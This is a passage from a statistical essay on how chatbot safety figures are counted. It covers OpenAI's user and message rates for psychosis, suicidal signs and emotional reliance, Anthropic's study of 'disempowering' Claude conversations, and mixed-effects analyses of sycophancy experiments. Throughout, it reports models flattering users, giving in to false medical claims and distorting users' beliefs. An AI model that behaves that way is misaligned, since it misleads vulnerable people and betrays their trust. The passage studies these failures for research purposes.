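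Because of rounding, a reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so v × s could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.23. It is about 0.2 for emotional reliance and a third for suicide, but the suicide figure is too high because the user rate uses a stricter definition than the message rate. Applying the looser definition to users would raise the user rate, and applying the stricter one to messages would lower the message rate, so either correction would make the ratio smaller.

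Affected users probably send more messages than average, if only because each message is another chance to be flagged. In a university study, *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), 18 of the 214 students who used a chatbot wrote over half of the messages. If a classifier had flagged a few of all the students' messages at random, the average flagged student would have sent more than three times as many messages as the average student.

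*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared heavy users of the chatbot's voice mode with randomly chosen ones. The heavy users' conversations more often contained signs such as loneliness or dependence, so v is probably well above one, at least for emotional reliance. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the average message count of affected users.

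### What independent messages would predict

If each message had the same independent chance p of being flagged, a user who sent n messages would have at least one flagged message with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the consumer product up to July 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. Gizmodo puts the traffic at about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 per user, which gives a realistic value for n. With n = 26 and p = 0.01%, the formula predicts that 0.26% of users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, just over a quarter of that.

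| Possible signs of | Predicted user rate | Reported user rate | Flagged messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.26% | 0.07% | 3.7 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans (mixed definitions) | 1.3% | 0.15% | 8.7 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.78% | 0.15% | 5.2 |

The last column, np/u, divides the average number of flagged messages per user by the share of users who have any, which gives the average number per affected user. It nearly equals the ratio of the predicted rate to the reported one, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to np when p is this small. If messages were independent, nearly every affected user would have exactly one flagged message, so a higher ratio means the flagged messages are concentrated in fewer users.

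Differences in how much people write have little effect on the prediction. Even for someone who sends 1,000 messages a week, the formula gives 9.5%, while multiplying the message rate by 1,000 gives 10%. Rounding matters more. For psychosis and mania, it leaves a gap of anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 6. The number of users had also grown by October, to about 800 million as implied by Gizmodo's calculation. Gizmodo's totals of 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages come to 3.2 messages per person.

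The same number sets a minimum for the design effect. Suppose researchers estimated the psychosis message rate by sampling users and labelling all their messages. Users with any flagged messages would have 3.7 of them on average, so the variance of the estimate would be at least about 3.7 times what it would be if messages were independent, and higher if the number of flagged messages varied among those users. If every user sent 26 messages, the intraclass correlation (ρ) would be at least 0.11.

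Two patterns can produce this concentration. Some people may show signs of psychosis week after week, or many people may have one bad evening and send four alarming messages in a row. Telling these apart requires data on individual users over time. Phang and colleagues had such data for emotional cues, which they detected with classifiers in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy voice users. For most users, most of the classifiers fired in fewer than 1% of conversations. For the top tenth, they fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of conversations. At least for emotional cues, lasting differences between users seem to explain much of the concentration.

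### Classifier errors

As with the long logs of the 19 participants, false alarms inflate a count of users proportionally more than a count of messages. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, at random, it would add 0.001 percentage points to the message rate, a tenth of the reported 0.01%. At 26 messages per user, it would add about 0.026 points to the user rate, more than a third of the reported 0.07%. At an error rate of one in 37,000, false alarms alone would flag 0.07% of users but account for only about a quarter of the flagged messages.

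Missed messages lower the message rate much more than the user rate. A classifier that catches only half of the messages it should flag will halve the message rate, but a user with four such messages still has a 94% chance of being flagged at least once.

Both kinds of error make the user rate look too high relative to the message rate. If errors are independent from one message to the next, the true concentration must be greater than it appears in the table. But errors may also be clustered by user. A novelist who spends a week writing dialogue for a delusional character could trigger dozens of false alarms, which would look just like a real case in the data.

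OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The classifier in McBain and colleagues' study shows the same difficulty. On 370 hand-labelled conversations, it had a specificity of 95%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 5% of those that did not qualify. At that rate, the full collection would produce as many false alarms as there are conversations in the 4.90% estimate. Either the classifier did better on ordinary conversations than on the hand-labelled ones, or a large part of that estimate is error.

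### Time windows

If people's behaviour is steady, the length of the observation window affects the user rate but not the message rate. If the window were so short that each user sent only one message, the two rates would be equal.

OpenAI's user figures cover one week and are a poor guide to yearly rates. Among people who use ChatGPT every week, if the same 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly rate is also 0.07%. If each week's cases are instead an independent draw from the group, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)⁵², or about 3.6%. The actual rate is somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about fifty.

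Phang and colleagues followed heavy voice users for up to three months and found that most triggered the classifiers about as often throughout, although a few came to trigger them noticeably more or less often. This suggests the lower end of the range for emotional reliance, but it is weaker evidence about psychosis and mania, which often come in episodes. Surveys of mental illness usually cover the past year or a whole lifetime, so their results are not directly comparable with 0.07%.

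Measuring by week also affects who is in the denominator. Someone who opens ChatGPT daily counts in every week's figure, while someone who uses it one week in four counts in only a quarter of them. If people in distress use ChatGPT more regularly than others, the weekly rate overstates their share of everyone who uses it over a year. Frequent users can also differ in other ways. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each, but it did not find this pattern in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

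### People, workload and exposure

The user rate is the right one for estimating how many people may need help. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding categories can count people twice because the categories overlap. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of those groups is 0.15% of users, so the total is 2.4 million if nobody is in both and 1.2 million if the groups are identical.

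News reports have also confused the units. heise online's *ChatGPT*, an article about the release, describes 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations, then multiplies it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. But 1.2 million is a number of people, each of whom may have had several such conversations.

The message rate is more useful than the user rate for planning a review team's workload. At 18 billion messages a week, a rate of 0.01% is 1.8 million messages and 0.05% is 9 million. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If reviewers read each affected user's recent history instead of each flagged message, they would have 560,000 histories a week in the psychosis and mania category, and each would take longer to read than a single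 message.

Neither rate shows how often people in distress receive a bad reply, which depends on how many risky exchanges each person has and how often the chatbot fails in them. OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of GPT-5's responses to difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems as compliant with its guidelines. If each response had an independent 8% chance of failing, someone with four such exchanges would have a 28% chance of receiving at least one bad reply.

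OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It reports that non-compliant responses in real traffic fell by 65%, but does not give the level before or after. Failures are also probably not independent, since OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Bad replies may therefore be concentrated among people who talk to the chatbot for hours. If so, fewer people would receive a bad reply than if failures were independent, but some would receive many.

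### Risk that appears only across messages

All the calculations so far count a user as affected when at least one message shows a warning sign, but some risks are visible only across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless alone but take on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Those signs may be in a separate conversation.

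For example, a user might say in one chat that they haven't slept for two nights and feel invincible, then ask in a new chat the next day for the quickest route for a 14-hour drive. A rater who saw only the second chat would have no reason to flag it, and a rater who saw only the first might not flag it either. The danger comes from the combination, so a rater would need the user's history to see it.

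Message rates do not show how common such combinations are. Suppose that in a given week 2% of users express despair and 2% ask how much of some medicine is dangerous, which nurses, parents and crime writers also have reason to ask. The share of users who did both could be anywhere from zero to 2%, because the totals do not determine the overlap, as with Robinson's census regions. Samples of separate conversations, such as the 1.5 million that Anthropic analysed, do not link conversations by the same user.

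Other properties depend on order or quantity. Escalation is a change between earlier and later messages. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships or obligations. This describes how someone lives, and while a user may mention it in a message, many people who rely on a chatbot this way never will. Phang and colleagues also note that harm from repeated use may not be detectable from the conversations at all.

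A classifier that labels messages one at a time will miss these users even if it labels every message correctly. Lowering its threshold would catch some of them but would also flag many people who asked an ordinary question. The remedy is to label a longer stretch of the user's history as one unit.

OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT. A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and the chatbot can consult them when a later conversation raises a serious concern. OpenAI tested them in simulated high-risk scenarios spanning several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

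These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not report the starting levels or the number of scenarios. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also cannot measure how often such patterns occur among real users. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited, unspecified period, so an older warning sign would be missing when the chatbot answers a later request.

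## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million separate conversations

OpenAI published rates for both users and messages, but the largest comparable study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, uses only conversations as its unit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", their term for conversations that lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

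Transcripts seldom show what people truly value, so the team mostly measured the potential for such harm. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and kept 110,233 (7.4%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on three kinds of distortion potential (of reality, value judgements and actions). It also rated four "amplifying factors": the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. For reality distortion, letting a wrong statistic pass might be rated mild, and confirming a delusion severe.

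Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. The team also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, which they call actualized reality distortion. They found it in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. They consider this a lower bound because people can act on bad advice without telling the chatbot.

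Sharma and colleagues write that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts", so they could not follow users from one conversation to the next. This affects even the severity ratings, because a user must hand over many decisions in different areas of life to be rated severe for action distortion. A user who does this in one long conversation can meet that definition, but may receive only mild ratings if they open a new chat for each decision.

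### The published interval

The team calculated its intervals with the Wilson score method, which treats conversations as independent. For an observed rate p̂ in n conversations, the 95% interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The more familiar formula puts the observed rate under the square root, which works badly when a sample contains only a few cases. With 1.5 million conversations, it nearly agrees with the Wilson interval. A rate of 0.048% is about 720 conversations, and the familiar formula gives a margin of ±0.0035 percentage points. The Wilson interval runs from 0.0446% to 0.0516%, which rounds to the published figures.

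To allow for clustering by user, we can divide n by a design effect and recalculate.

| Design effect | 95% interval | Fewest users who could account for the 720 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 0.045% to 0.052% | 720 |
| 2 | 0.043% to 0.053% | 360 |
| 3 | 0.042% to 0.054% | 240 |

As with OpenAI's figures, the design effect for a rare outcome is at least the average number of flagged items per affected user, which is the minimum given in the last column. The design effect is approximately Σcᵢ²/Σcᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of flagged conversations from user i in the sample. A design effect of 3 means that, for each flagged conversation, the sample contains on average two other flagged conversations from the same user.

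That may be pessimistic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a later sample of a million conversations, which the team reduced to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. If the filter kept one conversation per user, the average user had supplied about 1.6. The December sample was larger and covered only a week, so it may contain more conversations per user, and a few very heavy users could raise the design effect considerably. But even with a design effect of 3, the estimate is close to one conversation in 2,000.

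The published interval is right for estimating what share of that week's conversations the classifier would flag, however much the conversations cluster by user, because the team selected each conversation separately and at random. Clustering matters when the rate is meant to describe how people use Claude in general, since another week would bring in different people.

Labelling errors are a bigger problem than clustering here. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screening model discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe distortion potential. It missed fewer severe cases than mild ones. If it missed a tenth of the severe reality distortion cases, the true rate would be about 0.084%, well outside a margin of ±0.0044 percentage points around 0.076%.

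False alarms would instead inflate the count. The team looked for actualized reality distortion only in the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of those conversations that lacked it, about 340 of the 720 cases would be false alarms. The team checked this classifier on only a handful of real examples.

The validation of the severity ratings is also nested, because its 350 cases are 50 conversations rated on seven scales each. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human labeller in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. If the 350 cases were independent, the margin of error on the 74% would be ±4.6 points, but if all seven ratings of a conversation tended to be right or wrong together, it would be closer to ±12.

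Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and say their approach should not be read as providing "high-precision estimates or definitive quantification". Readers could easily conclude otherwise from an interval only 0.007 points wide.

### How many people are affected

The design effect sets only a minimum for the number of affected users. A design effect of 2 could mean 360 people with two flagged conversations each, or one person with 27 and 693 people with one each.

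Even an exact count of users in the sample would be a poor guide to the number affected that week. Suppose the team sampled one in twenty of the week's conversations. The 720 cases would then represent about 14,400 in the full traffic. That would mean 14,400 affected users if each had one such conversation, or 2,880 if each had five. Random sampling would rarely pick two conversations from the same user, so the 720 cases would still come from about 650 users in the second scenario. The sample would therefore contain a similar number of users in both scenarios, although the number affected differs by a factor of five.

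To show what their rates mean at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of these would involve severe reality distortion potential. The sampling margin is about ±4,400 conversations, or ±7,600 with a design effect of 3. Both margins are probably much smaller than the error from applying Claude's rate to another product. The team expects rates to vary substantially between companies, because models behave differently and attract different users.

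The daily figure of 76,000 also counts conversations. Over a week it adds up to 532,000, which could come from 532,000 people with one conversation each or 76,000 people with one every day. In its summary of the study, Anthropic moves from conversations to people when it writes that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". This is very likely true, but the study can't show how many. Identity linking rates for users and conversations would help, as they did with OpenAI's figures.

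### The rising trend in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down to study trends. They classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,857 from each full month. Moderate or severe distortion potential became more common, especially after May 2025.

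The team calculated each month's interval by bootstrapping. They drew 500 samples, with replacement, from that month's conversations and measured how much the rate varied. This treats every rated conversation as independent, even if one user supplied dozens of them. Resampling users would be safer, but the trend would probably remain. At a rate of 5%, a month's data give a margin of ±0.2 percentage points if conversations are independent and ±0.4 with a design effect of 4. Errors of this size are unlikely to produce a steady climb over several months.

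A change in who gives ratings could easily raise the overall rate of flagged conversations. Suppose 10% of rated conversations come from people who bring Claude their personal problems, and raters flag 10% of those conversations but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then 1.9%. If the first group's share of the ratings grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 4.6%, even though Claude and every user behave as before. Error bars would not reveal this, however they were calculated, because the rate did rise among the conversations in the data.

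The pool of ratings seems to have changed. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while software development's share of the conversations shrank. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users may have fewer basic failures to complain about, which would leave emotional conversations overrepresented. They also found that distortion potential rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift between topics can't explain the whole trend. But the people who rate conversations about relationships may also have changed, for example from people who want help with a wedding speech to people in the middle of a breakup.

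New users can drive a trend like this, as *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found for Bing Copilot. The study followed about 12,000 users over six months of 2024 and compared them with daily samples of all conversations. In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, while more complex tasks became more common. Changes in the overall population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, mainly because people who joined later had different habits from the start. The study measured tasks and writing style rather than harm, so it makes this explanation for Anthropic's trend plausible but does not confirm it.

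The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to them. They note that the rise was gradual and that several causes may have combined to produce it. Anthropic's summary states near the top that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing, and explains only later that the evidence comes from rated conversations and that the cause is unknown.

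Researchers could narrow down the causes by looking only at people who gave ratings both before and after May 2025. A rise among them could not come from new users, although they might have changed what they talk about or what they rate. To isolate the effect of the model, researchers could have old and new versions continue the same conversations. Anthropic did something similar in its study of personal guidance, giving newer models real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. A change in users can't explain the difference, because the test keeps their side of the conversation fixed up to the new reply.

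Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This could mean that users like being validated, but it could also reflect the mix of users, since people who confide in Claude may give more generous ratings whatever it replies. The team found the same pattern across topics but did not compare each user's ratings of flagged and unflagged conversations, which would control for stable differences in generosity between users.

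### Vulnerability and distortion

In the December sample, distortion potential was more common in conversations where the user seemed more vulnerable. Claude may validate people more when they are in distress, but the pattern could also come from differences between people, as with the romantic replies in the 19 chat logs.

Suppose nine in ten users talk to Claude mostly about work, and 1% of their conversations show vulnerability and 1% show distortion potential. The other tenth talk mostly about their personal lives, and the rates in their conversations are 20% and 8%. Assume everyone has the same number of conversations and vulnerability has no effect on distortion potential for either type of user. Across all conversations, distortion potential would still appear in 5.8% of those with a vulnerable user and only 1.6% of the rest, because most of the vulnerable conversations come from the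 second type of user.

Topic and length could have a similar effect. The team found moderate or severe distortion potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. A conversation with 200 exchanges also has more opportunities than a short one for both a confession of distress and an unwise reply. The same model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation that caused an error on one scale may also have caused an error on the other.

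None of this matters much for deciding which conversations to monitor, which is the main use Sharma and colleagues propose for the amplifying factors. A correlation is enough to show where distortion is more common. To find out whether distress changes how Claude treats someone, researchers would need several conversations per person so that they could separate within-user from between-user effects.

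### Percentages based on group summaries

The team also estimated how distortion happens, for example through flattery or invented facts. It used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a description of each group.

For reality distortion, this reduced 7,200 conversations to 132 group descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each description with the mechanisms it mentioned, and the team used the group sizes to estimate how many conversations involved each mechanism. By these estimates, flattering validation was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare.

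All conversations in a group receive the same label, so their intraclass correlation is 1 by construction. The groups contain about 55 conversations on average, so the effective sample size is at most 132. For a mechanism present in half of the conversations, the margin of error would be ±1.2 percentage points with 7,200 independent conversations but more than ±8 points with 132 independent descriptions. The paper says its error bars use the Wilson method but doesn't say which of these two sample sizes it used.

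The problem is worse for the analysis of how users treat the chatbot as an authority, which covers 539 conversations in only eight groups. If the groups were of equal size, changing the label on one description would move an estimate by 12.5 percentage points.

Wider intervals would not correct the error of applying a group's description to every conversation in it. If a description says that users "frequently" asked for reassurance, the calculation counts every conversation in the group as a case. Common behaviours can therefore look almost universal, while behaviours too rare to appear in any description disappear. This is a version of the ecological fallacy that Robinson demonstrated with census data. In a manual check, Tamkin and colleagues also found that about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that descriptions were sometimes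 unfaithful to the transcripts. Labelling a random sample of the 7,200 conversations directly would avoid relying on group descriptions, and a model could do the labelling so that no person has to read the conversations.

### What a company could publish without identities

Sharma and colleagues say one of their main limitations is that the conversations are not linked to each other, and they recommend studies that follow users over several sessions. In its summary, Anthropic adds that its safeguards work mostly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

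Anthropic's systems can already connect conversations to accounts. Clio normally discards any group with too few distinct accounts, which requires counting them. In safety investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts, and Anthropic has used this to ban networks of accounts that were producing spam. The obstacle to user-level statistics is therefore mostly a matter of privacy policy, and several useful statistics would not reveal who anyone is:

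- The number of distinct accounts behind the 720 conversations, and behind the full sample.
- The number of affected accounts with one, two to four, or five or more flagged conversations.
- Confidence intervals from resampling accounts, each with all of its sampled conversations. The company would do the calculation internally and publish only the two endpoints.

To estimate the share of users affected in a week, the company would need a different sample. It could choose accounts at random and classify all their conversations from that week. The analysts would need only the total number of conversations and the number flagged for each account, so they would not have to see any text.

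Filtering for unique users, as in the study of personal guidance, is a simpler option. Keeping one random conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it discards information about how often a problem recurs. Heavy users also remain more likely to appear in the sample.

Small counts can still expose people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports only averages over more than 200 users, which shows that a company can publish user-level research under a strict minimum group size. Such minimums do not formally guarantee privacy, though. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum.

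Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result, are hard to apply to written descriptions. These guarantees are much easier to apply to counts. Adding or removing one account changes the number of affected accounts by at most one, so random noise of a few units would hide any individual account while barely changing a total in the hundreds. The result would still be a count of accounts, and some people have more than one.

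## Sycophancy experiments that reuse the same questions

Users rarely send a chatbot the same conversation, so a study of logs compares different questions as well as different people. Experiments can avoid this by giving every model the same questions under every condition, as many do when they study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Repeating the questions makes conditions easy to compare, but it also produces thousands of answers to the same set of questions.

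Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, studied whether language models side with a user's false medical claim. They drew 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers from US government health websites. A language model wrote a plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked the claims. A simulated user then put each claim to five open-weight models, while the team varied four things:

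- The user's role was layperson, nurse, medical student or physician.
- The user's evidence was nothing, an invented journal article, or an invented expert consensus.
- The claim came either in the first message (single-turn) or after the model had answered the question (multi-turn).
- The system prompt, a hidden instruction to the model, either contained the verified answer or did not.

The experiment has 48 conditions. With ten repetitions for each question and model, it has 1.2 million trials, but each question accounts for 2,400 of them. In multi-turn trials, models gave in 6.99% of the time. The margin of error would be ±0.07 percentage points if all trials were independent, and ±2.2 points if each question always produced the same outcome. The right margin for generalizing to other questions of this kind is between the two.

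### The mixed-effects model

Ping and colleagues analysed single-turn and multi-turn trials separately, with the same equation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × role + β₂ × evidence + β₃ × grounding + u_q + v_m.

Here p is the probability that a trial is sycophantic, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. For example, a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The equation uses the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, because a straight line fitted to p could fall below 0 or rise above 1.

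The β terms are fixed effects, which are the same for every question and model. β₀ is the log odds in the baseline condition, where a layperson has no evidence and the model has the verified answer. Each of the other β terms is the shift from that baseline for one alternative role, type of evidence or prompt. The exponential of a shift is an odds ratio, and a ratio of 2 means the odds double.

The last two terms are random intercepts. u_q is the amount by which question q shifts the log odds across all conditions and models, and v_m is the amount by which model m shifts them across all conditions and questions. The equation includes both because questions and models are crossed. The analyst assumes that both terms are normally distributed with mean 0, u_q with variance σ_q² and v_m with variance σ_m². All trials with question q share the same u_q, which accounts for their similarity.

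Ping and colleagues chose this model because an ordinary logistic regression ignores the grouping, which they say makes standard errors too small and false positives too common. They are right about overall rates and comparisons between different questions. But every question appears with every role, so a question's general difficulty largely cancels when they compare roles, as aᵢ did when one user received both a warm and a neutral reply. A role may still affect some questions or models more than others, and the equation has no random slopes, the terms that would allow for this.

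### Partial pooling

An analyst could calculate a separate sycophancy rate for each question, but small samples would make many of these rates extreme by chance. Using the overall rate for every question would hide real differences between questions. A mixed-effects model uses partial pooling, which estimates each question's rate as a compromise between its observed rate and the overall rate.

The calculation is simplest for a continuous outcome, using the notation from the first section. The difference between the average of n answers to one question and the overall mean has variance τ² + σ²/n. Only the τ² part comes from real differences between questions, so the model multiplies the observed difference by τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). This fraction equals nρ/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] and approaches 1 as n grows.

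For yes-or-no outcomes, the software instead solves an equation for each question. If s of its n answers were sycophantic, and p(u) is the probability that goes with an intercept of u, then the estimated u satisfies

s − n × p(u) = u/σ_q².

The left side is the difference between the observed and expected counts. If the right side were zero, the estimated rate would equal the observed rate. The right side pulls u towards zero, more strongly when σ_q² is small. The table applies this to a case where the average question has a 50% rate.

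| Sycophantic answers | Raw rate | Estimate if questions differ a lot (σ_q² = 2.85) | Estimate if they differ little (σ_q² = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 8.4% | 31.3% |

Partial pooling makes little difference to Ping and colleagues' question estimates because each question has hundreds of trials. It matters more when an analyst wants an estimate for every combination of groupings. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models in 54 languages on about 18 benchmarks, which produces hundreds of pairs, such as one model and one language. Its analysis gives each pair a random intercept, because separate fixed effects would overfit the sparse data.

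Ping and colleagues' equation has no intercept for each question-model pair. If one model is unusually prone to sycophancy on one question, that tendency can affect up to 240 multi-turn trials, but the equation treats those trials as independent after accounting for the question and the model separately.

### Results and denominators in the medical study

The table lists the main odds ratios.

| Comparison | Multi-turn | Single-turn |
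|---|---|---|
| Physician vs layperson | 2.62 | 1.83 |
| Medical student vs layperson | 2.19 | 1.91 |
| Nurse vs layperson | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Invented article vs no evidence | 0.63 | 1.46 |
| Invented consensus vs no evidence | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| Verified answer absent vs present | 2.30 | 4.93 |

Invented evidence made models more likely to give in when it came with the question, but less likely when it came after their answer. The two models whose reasoning the team analysed devoted a larger share of it to assessing the user's claim and evidence in multi-turn trials (24.1% against 18.2%). Ping and colleagues suggest that a second turn gives the model a separate chance to examine the evidence. The tone of the messages may also contribute, because in multi-turn trials the user without evidence asks whether the model is sure, while the user who cites a consensus begins by strongly disagreeing.

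The two settings also have different denominators, with 539,903 multi-turn trials and 599,982 single-turn trials. Multi-turn sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer, so the team dropped every multi-turn trial in which the model's first answer was wrong. In the single-turn setting, a model can adopt the false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge and still count as sycophantic.

The single-turn rate was 2.53%, so the multi-turn rate was 2.8 times as high. Dividing the multi-turn reversals by all multi-turn trials would lower the multi-turn rate to about 6.3%, still 2.5 times the single-turn rate. A fairer comparison would restrict both settings to questions that the model answers correctly without pressure. This would probably widen the gap, because the single-turn rate would no longer include cases where the model didn't know the answer. SycEval, an earlier benchmark with questions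 from the same collection, found more sycophancy in the single-turn setting, so which setting produces more may depend on the models and the messages.

Sycophancy varied greatly between questions. In single-turn trials, the standard deviation between questions (σ_q) was 4.21 in log-odds, so the odds of sycophancy were e^4.21, or about 67, times as high for a question one standard deviation above average as for an average question. The equivalent odds ratio for models was 3.2. In multi-turn trials, the odds ratios were 16 for questions and 5.6 for models.

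Sycophantic answers were most common on questions about epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a disease. These made up only 45 of the 500 questions but accounted for about a third of all sycophantic answers. A benchmark with twice as many of these questions would have an overall sycophancy rate of about 5.8% instead of 4.65%, even if every model behaved the same.

### Measuring variation between questions

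In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in five models that reason about images. The questions cover clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs that might invite stereotypes. In each trial, the user asserts a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a bare statement, as a belief, with strong conviction, with a claim to expertise, or with an appeal to what others think. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the final answer and the reasoning before it had become sycophantic, and the judgments of the answer and the reasoning nearly always agreed.

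The team kept an item for a given model only if the model answered it correctly without pressure. They applied this rule to both single-turn and multi-turn trials, which avoids the mismatch in the medical study. The final data have 13,548 trials but only 388 items, about 35 trials per item. The regression has a random intercept for item and fixed effects for model, dataset, type of pressure and setting.

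The intraclass correlation needs a new definition here, because a logistic regression has no separate σ² for single answers. The usual solution is to imagine that each answer comes from a hidden continuous tendency, and that the answer is sycophantic when the tendency is above zero. The random part of that tendency follows a standard logistic distribution, which has variance π²/3, or about 3.29. The formula, also used in *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia*, is then

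ρ = σ_q²/(σ_q² + π²/3).

Islam and colleagues estimated an item variance of 2.853 for sycophantic answers, so ρ = 2.853/(2.853 + 3.290) = 46.4%. After accounting for the fixed effects, almost half of the remaining variance in the hidden tendency to answer sycophantically lies between items.

This figure should not be used directly in the design effect formula, which uses the correlation between the yes-or-no labels themselves. For a model and condition with a 50% rate, an item variance of 2.853 implies a correlation between labels of about 0.33.

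*A Multilevel Analysis of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Effect on Preterm Births in Georgia* points out that the ICC is hard to interpret in a logistic model and recommends the median odds ratio instead. To calculate it, imagine drawing two items at random and dividing the higher odds by the lower. The difference between their intercepts has variance 2σ_q², and half of all such differences are larger than 0.6745 standard deviations in one direction or the other. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* therefore gives the formula

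median odds ratio = exp(0.6745 × √(2σ_q²)).

With a variance of 2.853, the result is about 5.0. If the same model faces the same pressure on two random items from one dataset, the odds of a sycophantic answer will typically be about five times as high for the more susceptible item. This is similar in size to the effect of changing the type of pressure. In single-turn trials, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 4.1 times as high under an appeal to what others think as under an expression of conviction, and 6.5 times as high under a claim to expertise.

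### Effects for one question and effects on average

An odds ratio from a mixed-effects model compares conditions for the same question. It is usually further from 1 than the odds ratio calculated from overall rates, even when neither contains any error.

If a claim to expertise raises the rate of sycophancy from 10% to 50% on one question and from 50% to 90% on another, the odds ratio is 9 for each question. The average rate across the two questions rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of only 5.4. The 9 is a conditional effect, because it holds the question constant, and the 5.4 is a population-average effect.

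The following approximation relates them on the log-odds scale:

β_average ≈ β_conditional/√(1 + 0.346σ_q²).

With Islam and colleagues' variance of 2.853, the square root is 1.41, so averaging over items shrinks the log odds ratio by about 29%. For a given item and model, the odds in their single-turn trials were 18.2 times as high with a bare statement as with an expression of conviction. Averaging over items reduces this ratio to about 7.8. The overall rates, 57.9% and 24.0%, give an odds ratio of only 4.4 because they also average over the five models and the datasets.

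The conditional effect suits a developer who wants to know how a change of phrasing affects the answer to a particular question. The population-average effect is better for predicting how many more sycophantic answers the change would produce across a population of questions. Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate the population-average effect directly. The analyst makes a working guess about how answers to the same question correlate, then calculates clustered standard errors that remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong.

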